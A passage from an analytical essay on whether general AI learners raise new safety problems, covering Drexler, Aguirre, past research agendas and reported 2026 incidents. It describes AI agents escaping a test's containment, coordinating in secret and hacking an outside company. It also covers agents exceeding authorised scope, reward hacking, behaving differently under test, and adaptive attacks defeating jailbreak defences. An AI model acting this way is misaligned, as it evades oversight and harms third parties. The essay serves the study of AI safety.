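Drexler applies the same idea to an AI adviser. Suppose a plan would earn a client $100,000, and the client has a 50% chance of accepting it if the advice is honest and a 90% chance if the advice is exaggerated. If the developers score the adviser by average earnings, honest advice scores $50,000 and exaggerated advice scores $90,000, so training favours exaggeration. If they score it by what the plan would earn once accepted, both kinds of advice score $100,000, so exaggeration gains nothing. He acknowledges that competition could still reward advice that is appealing but harmful.

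Drexler's proposal is weaker when the client can't describe the job in advance. Byrnes uses Jeff Bezos as an example, since nobody could have ordered a modern cloud computing service in 1994. The proposal includes services that suggest ideas and ask the client questions, which could help. But if those services have to discover a business and decide how to run it over several years, the system as a whole starts to resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

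Drexler accepts that services could help people with bad intentions, make manipulative or addictive products more effective, and even make it easier to build a dangerous general agent. He doubts that anyone would have much reason to build such an agent, because the services could already do everything useful that it could.

### General-purpose agents in 2026

The products on sale in 2026 count against part of this forecast. Drexler expected developers to build broad ability by combining systems that each did one thing well. Instead, companies train one large model and sell it for many kinds of work. Anthropic's Claude models write software, work on mathematics and learn unfamiliar games. Customers evidently value an agent they can move between jobs without commissioning a new product each time.

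General agents are also beginning to do AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) says that the leading American laboratories have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. It predicts that their effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of them AI. Drexler expected this kind of automation to use many specialised tools. He also thought that basic AI research could run quickly without directly affecting the outside world, while people set its goals and monitored it from outside. That separation is harder to maintain if the researchers are agents with access to computers and networks. Anthropic warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, how people secure, monitor and shape them would matter much more.

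Other parts of Drexler's account have held up better. He saw little reason to build agents that continually transform themselves, and no leading company is known to sell a general agent that does this. Developers still train each new version separately. Improvement comes from an organisation of people, computers and AI systems, which is close to his picture of progress without a single self-improving machine.

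The sales also don't show that bounded services couldn't provide the same abilities, since training one broad model may have been cheaper or quicker. Drexler meant his proposal partly as advice about what to build, and it isn't bad advice just because companies chose otherwise.

An obvious defence of Drexler is that a general agent becomes a bounded service whenever someone gives it a bounded task. This defence depends on the agent staying within the task, and in 2026 some agents went outside the limits of the tests they had been given. A translator that has no way to send a message is limited by its design, while a general agent translating the same page may have many other actions available.

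### Aguirre's three-part account

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes the greatest danger to a combination of properties. He describes AGI as a system with high autonomy (acting independently), high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), at or above the level of the most capable people. His definition of generality covers both competence across a broad range of tasks and the ability to adapt, so it includes general-purpose learning.

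On this account, a system can excel in one of these respects without posing the same danger. AlphaZero is extremely good at a few games but can't play any others. A chatbot may cover almost every subject but leave a person to decide what to do with its answers. Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that a system that did the same could replace them rather than just help them. Such a system would gain power largely because people and companies would hand over more and more decisions to it.

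He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, meaning powerful systems that stay under human control because they lack at least one of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, which makes them responsible for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Makers of more limited systems would be legally protected from that liability. He also wants limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI.

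Aguirre's account fits the danger of losing control better than the danger of misuse. The virus-designing model in Transformer's argument has little autonomy or generality, but could still contribute to a catastrophe. Aguirre expects tools to cause disruption, but thinks people can govern their risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. That may be too optimistic about biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

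A rule based on the combination would also have to account for how easily people can add a missing property. A company could sell a general model that only answers questions, and a customer could turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. Aguirre suggests joining tools into larger systems under human oversight, but such a system could have all three properties even if no single tool does. An inspector would have to examine both the model the company sold and the system the customer built with it.

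## How these questions differ from the unsolved problems of present systems

The AI systems people already use have unsolved safety problems. A hiring program may favour one group over another, a driverless car may misread a road sign, and a chatbot may help someone plan a crime. According to the argument about general-purpose learning, a general learner would raise questions that these systems don't. Testing that claim requires knowing what already goes wrong and why. Researchers wrote several agendas of unsolved problems between 2015 and 2021. Some also predicted what would go wrong in more advanced systems, and events have since tested a few of those predictions.

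### The research agendas of 2015 to 2021

The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) has separate parts for short-term and long-term research, but groups the technical problems in both under the same four headings. Verification means checking that engineers built the system correctly, and validity means checking that it was the right system to build. Security means keeping out people who want to manipulate the system, and control means being able to fix it if it was built wrong.

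| Heading | Short-term example | Added for the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a driverless car's software meets its requirements | Systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves |
| Validity | The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and cleans it up again | Whether a system keeps its goals as it improves |
| Security | Hackers who break into a system | A system that breaks out of its container |
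| Control | Handing control of a car back to the driver | A system that has reason to prevent its own shutdown |

The shared headings suggest that the long-term problems continue the short-term ones, but the last column lists the best candidates for new problems. The new verification problem comes from mathematical logic. Suppose a system designs a better version of itself and will switch it on only after proving that whatever the new version proves is true. If the new version uses the same rules of proof, the old one has to prove that its own rules never lead to a falsehood. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove even its own consistency. The system could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

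No leading developer is known to let a system approve its successor by formal proof, so this problem has mattered little in practice so far. The Future of Life Institute's survey left open whether other ways of checking would have a similar problem. They might in a looser sense, since a language model that reviews its successor's code may share the faults it is looking for.

The survey's example of an unstable goal is a system designed to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then arrives at a complete scientific account of human beings that doesn't include souls. Its instructions no longer refer to anything, even though it hasn't misunderstood them and nobody scored it on the wrong measure. A system that reads X-rays can't have this problem, because it never revises its concept of a patient.

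Steinhardt drew the distinction differently. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* asked whether AI deserves as much care as a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He firmly answered yes to the first question, because machine learning fell short of ordinary engineering standards. Models were opaque and fragile, and they had no separate parts that engineers could repair one at a time, so any change affected the whole model. No one could predict when a model trained in one setting would work in another.

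His answer to the second was a tentative yes. He described five routes to a global catastrophe:

- cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI
- autonomous weapons
- a capable system with too narrow a goal
- sudden mass unemployment
- systems too opaque for people to intervene in

He thought each was unlikely, but that the total risk could still be large. For instance, if each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

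Steinhardt also gave reasons why advanced AI might be harder to control than other machines. An agent can act in many more ways than a bridge can collapse. A system that learns quickly may change too fast for trial and error. Engineers can judge a bridge by a few well-understood properties, such as the strength of its steel, but nobody knows the equivalent properties for a system that does thousands of jobs. These are reasons to expect existing methods to miss failures, not descriptions of new kinds of failure.

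In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents rather than catastrophe, defining accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to be careful, or cover a mess so that its camera no longer registered any dirt. It might need feedback from its owner more often than the owner was willing to give it. While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket, and habits it had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory. None of these accidents requires a general learner, but most become harder to prevent as the robot takes on more kinds of work.

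*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), the last of the four agendas, has no separate section for the long term. It groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, the last of which includes the security of the computers that AI systems run on. By then, several problems that had once sounded remote had examples. GPT-3 gained the ability to do arithmetic as OpenAI made it larger, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Users of another model discovered only after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made its pictures much better, and testers could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

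### Where the listed problems stand

Bias in language models has become less obvious without going away. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared how models responded to text in African American English and in standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the models tended to say positive things. But they matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often suggested convicting them of crimes. The researchers could show this with a simple comparison once they had thought of testing dialect. A general learner would make many kinds of decisions for which nobody had yet thought of the right comparison.

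Unusual inputs still cause trouble even in well-studied tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a driverless car must handle stop signs printed on shirts, attached to open gates, or held upside down by a police officer. Prospect says unusual events, such as a box falling off a lorry, are one reason these cars have taken much longer to develop than people expected. It adds that programs that predict conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals.

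The results are worse when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts designed to make language models misbehave. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of them. A defence can therefore do very well in tests because its testers didn't try hard enough to break it.

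This also affects misuse, since companies rely partly on training their models to refuse dangerous requests. Steinhardt warned that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it needs no rare material. Hendrycks and colleagues expected models trained for hacking to reduce the skill that attackers need. Companies now also monitor how people use their models, but they can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

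Researchers have better tools for dealing with opacity than they did in 2015, but they still can't read a network's aims. Schliesser's definition of opacity in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) explains why better tools may not be enough. A process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't follow its steps from input to useful result in time to act on them. A manager who has one minute to approve a plan can't follow 500 pages of reasoning, even if every page is clear. A faster system could therefore become more opaque to its users without becoming harder to understand in principle.

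Reward hacking, once a textbook example, now occurs in commercial training tasks, including the programming tests in Anthropic's experiment. Researchers partly know how to limit its effects, as that experiment showed, but nobody has a general solution.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often divide these problems into near-term and long-term ones, and by 2016 the division had become a dispute between two groups. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the groups "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they shared an interest in AI itself.

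Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the labels can mean:

- **Capabilities:** whether a problem comes from current systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether its effects are immediate or lie far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand it.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

The differences between near-term and long-term problems are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. A biased hiring program is a current system, for example, but if it keeps a group out of a profession, the group's grandchildren may be poorer as a result. Prunkl and Whittlestone think these labels have led researchers to neglect cases like this, in which today's systems have lasting effects.

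The labels also obscure what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when such AI will arrive. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had already suggested that it was too early for such work when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

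A single research agenda can be both practical and long-term. Amodei and colleagues called their five problems "practical", while Olah, one of those colleagues, called them "long-term" when he announced the paper. Both descriptions fit, because people could start work on the problems right away but would most need the answers later.

None of the four dimensions is the same as being new in kind. Even extremity differs from the standard of whether anyone can undo the result, because a very large harm can be easier to reverse than a small one. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, but prices recovered most of the loss the same day. A wrongful conviction harms far fewer people, but nobody can give back the years spent in prison.

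Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that separating near-term and long-term issues is a mistake. Research directions and policies chosen for today's systems could affect what happens with later ones, and people working on today's problems could use forecasting by those who study the distant future. This is a good reason for the groups to cooperate, but it leaves open whether the same methods will work on the later problems.

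The division also affects where attention and money go. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to making AGI the sole focus when existing models already need urgent regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the stronger claim that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. Attention to present harms has held steady, and in some cases grown, as talk of extinction has increased. It might have grown faster without that talk, but this is hard to test. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the arguments for catastrophic AI risk are weak, poverty, global health and climate change have a stronger claim on the same resources.

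### Reasons to expect continuity

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano gave one reason to expect future safety problems to resemble present ones. He thought developers might build AGI mainly by making existing techniques more powerful, without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. In that case, researchers can already study the kind of system they will have to make safe.

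Christiano imagined a company run entirely by an AI system that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. With enough ability, the system would become good at making cheaper products, but also at influencing governments and extorting money from people. This is the same fault as the vacuum cleaner's on a larger scale, since profit leaves out most of what people care about. Christiano saw the problem as continuous with present ones, but he did not think existing methods could fix it. He said nobody had a ready approach for training such a system to pursue human values.

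Steinhardt (2023) later took a similar approach in *Aligning Massive Models*, where he tried to connect failures in current systems to the ones people fear in future systems. His subject was alignment with the designer's intentions, which matters for both chatbots and general learners.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but for different reasons. They compare AI to technologies such as electricity, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Much of their argument concerns adoption. Laboratories may invent things quickly, but turning an invention into a product takes longer, and changing how organisations work takes longer still. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields.

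Slow adoption gives people a chance to find faults while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it, so it would never get as far as running a factory. They also regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, using AI to help detect it.

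The two arguments have different weaknesses. A fundamentally new way to build AI would remove the basis for Christiano's argument, but organisations might still try the new systems on small jobs first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Very fast adoption of existing techniques would remove the safety margin that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, without affecting Christiano's argument. The paperclip example also works only for faults that appear when little is at stake, because a robot that behaved well until it controlled a factory would pass every earlier trial.

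Others support continuity by how they define the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between research on catastrophic risks and research on other risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) proposes reconnecting AI safety with the older practices of safety engineering, which it describes as useful for both immediate and longer-term problems. Both are reasonable ways to organise research, but one field can contain problems that need very different methods. Medicine, for example, covers both broken legs and new viruses, and success in treating the first is little evidence of success with the second.

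### Reasons to expect a break

Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on a system not knowing some fact it could discover, or not being able to think of some strategy. Many present safety methods would fail this condition. The warehouse owner in the earlier example was safe from a hidden complaints form only until the system worked out how to hide it. Anthropic's argument that Claude Mythos was not strategic enough to spread misaligned aims unnoticed also fails the condition.

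This condition is strict, but a method that fails it may still be useful. A child lock on a cupboard works only while the child cannot open it, yet parents are right to fit one, and they know roughly when it will stop working. Developers have no similar estimate of when an AI system will gain an ability that makes a safeguard fail, and they may not notice when it does.

The history of technology gives another reason to expect new kinds of AI to raise different safety problems. In the 1890s, New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses. Their manure spread disease, so the city swept it up and carted it away. When cars replaced the horses, the manure problem disappeared, most work on it lost its value, and exhaust fumes became the new problem. Collisions remained a problem but needed new solutions, such as airbags. Some researchers think present work on AI safety could similarly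 prove to depend on present ways of building AI.

Several features of AI that seem permanent could change in this way, including the practice of training a system before releasing it. That practice has mostly survived so far. But the proof-based worry about self-improving systems in the 2015 survey, one of the problems that looked most new in kind, became much less urgent when AI developed in a different direction. The comparison with horses is therefore a warning to people who predict new kinds of problems as well as to those who expect present methods to last.

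Engineers have already been through at least one change of this type. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that safety methods for electromechanical machines did not carry over to the new problems software raised, and they expect methods for ordinary software to do no better with machine learning. This history makes another such change more plausible. It also shows that engineers can build new methods afterward, but not that they would have time to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in aviation, strong safety rules have almost always come after a catastrophe.

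Byrnes expects the break to come when AI systems gain the full set of ingredients for open-ended learning. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* argues that if released models lack that full set and future models have it, there must be a transition. It might happen in a single new training run, which would leave developers with little experience of intermediate systems. The mathematical results of 2026 make such a sudden jump seem less likely, because the ingredients seem to be arriving separately. But a system that also learned through lasting changes to its weights would differ from the general models companies now sell, so Byrnes's transition may have begun but not finished.

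### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

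Each part of this has a precedent. An interest in the scoring program resembles reward hacking, and breaking into computers is ordinary hacking. The 2015 survey discussed a container that fails to hold an AI system, and suggested alarms that would respond to unexpected use of communication channels. It listed containment under long-term research on very general and capable systems, but eleven years later the problem was affecting a company's current models.

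Whether general learners raise new safety questions depends on which systems they are compared with, so anyone who says they do has to specify the comparison. An agent leaving its assigned test and attacking an outside company is a new type of failure compared with Deep Blue, but not compared with the agents of 2026. As present systems become more general, fewer failures will remain that only future systems could produce.

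The incident also counts against the idea that many AI systems can keep one another in check. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining the attack, about one of the 1,200 would have joined. Instead, 700 did, which suggests that the agents shared a tendency, influenced one another, or both.

It is also a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect trials to reveal faults before anyone trusts a system with much. Here the trial itself harmed an outside company. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Testing an agent that can break into other computers is low-stakes only if the container keeps the agent from reaching them.

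What happened next fits their account better. OpenAI investigated, published its findings, and paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, as Reuters reported, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The usual cycle of failure, diagnosis and repair was still working, though the repair was incomplete. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another agent in training got around the limits on its internet access.

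These events are weak evidence about the break Byrnes expects. The agents could share information, but their weights did not change as they worked, and nobody has reported that their aims changed because of something they discovered. The events show that broadly competent agents can act in ways nobody planned for, but not how well the same tests and repairs would work on a system that kept learning for months.

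### Present and expected problems compared

The table applies the three standards of novelty to eight problems as they would arise in a general learner. The first standard, a type of failure that earlier systems could not have produced, has two columns because the answer depends on which earlier systems the learner is compared with. Opacity has no row because it is a reason people miss the other failures rather than a failure itself.

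The row on systems that behave differently under test is the hardest to fill in. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when a program was monitoring them, and cars that Volkswagen engineers designed to cheat emissions tests. Evolution or an engineer had already built in the trick in those cases. A general learner could work out such a trick for itself, but OpenAI has already found signs that its current models recognise tests.

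| Problem | New compared with narrow systems? | New compared with the systems of 2026? | Can existing assurance miss it? | Could the results be impossible to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | No | No | Yes, if nobody thinks of the right comparison | Sometimes, as with a wrongful conviction |
| Failure on unusual inputs | No | No | Yes, if nobody can describe the inputs in advance | Depends on the job |
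| Failure on hostile inputs | No | No | Yes, because tests can't rule out a better attack | Depends on the job |
| Reward hacking | No | No | Yes, where people can't easily recognise a good result | Usually not, unless the system controls something vital |
| Misuse | No | No | Partly, since testers can check for known dangers | Yes, as with the release of a virus |
| Agents leaving their authorised scope | Largely | No | Partly, since tests caught it in GPT-6.1 Astra | Sometimes, as with leaked data |
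| Behaving differently under test | Partly | No | Yes, if behaviour in tests is the only evidence | Depends on what the tests missed |
| Aims that change through a system's own discoveries | Yes | Probably, since experiments have shown only limited versions | Yes, if the change comes after the tests | Possibly, if the system resists correction |
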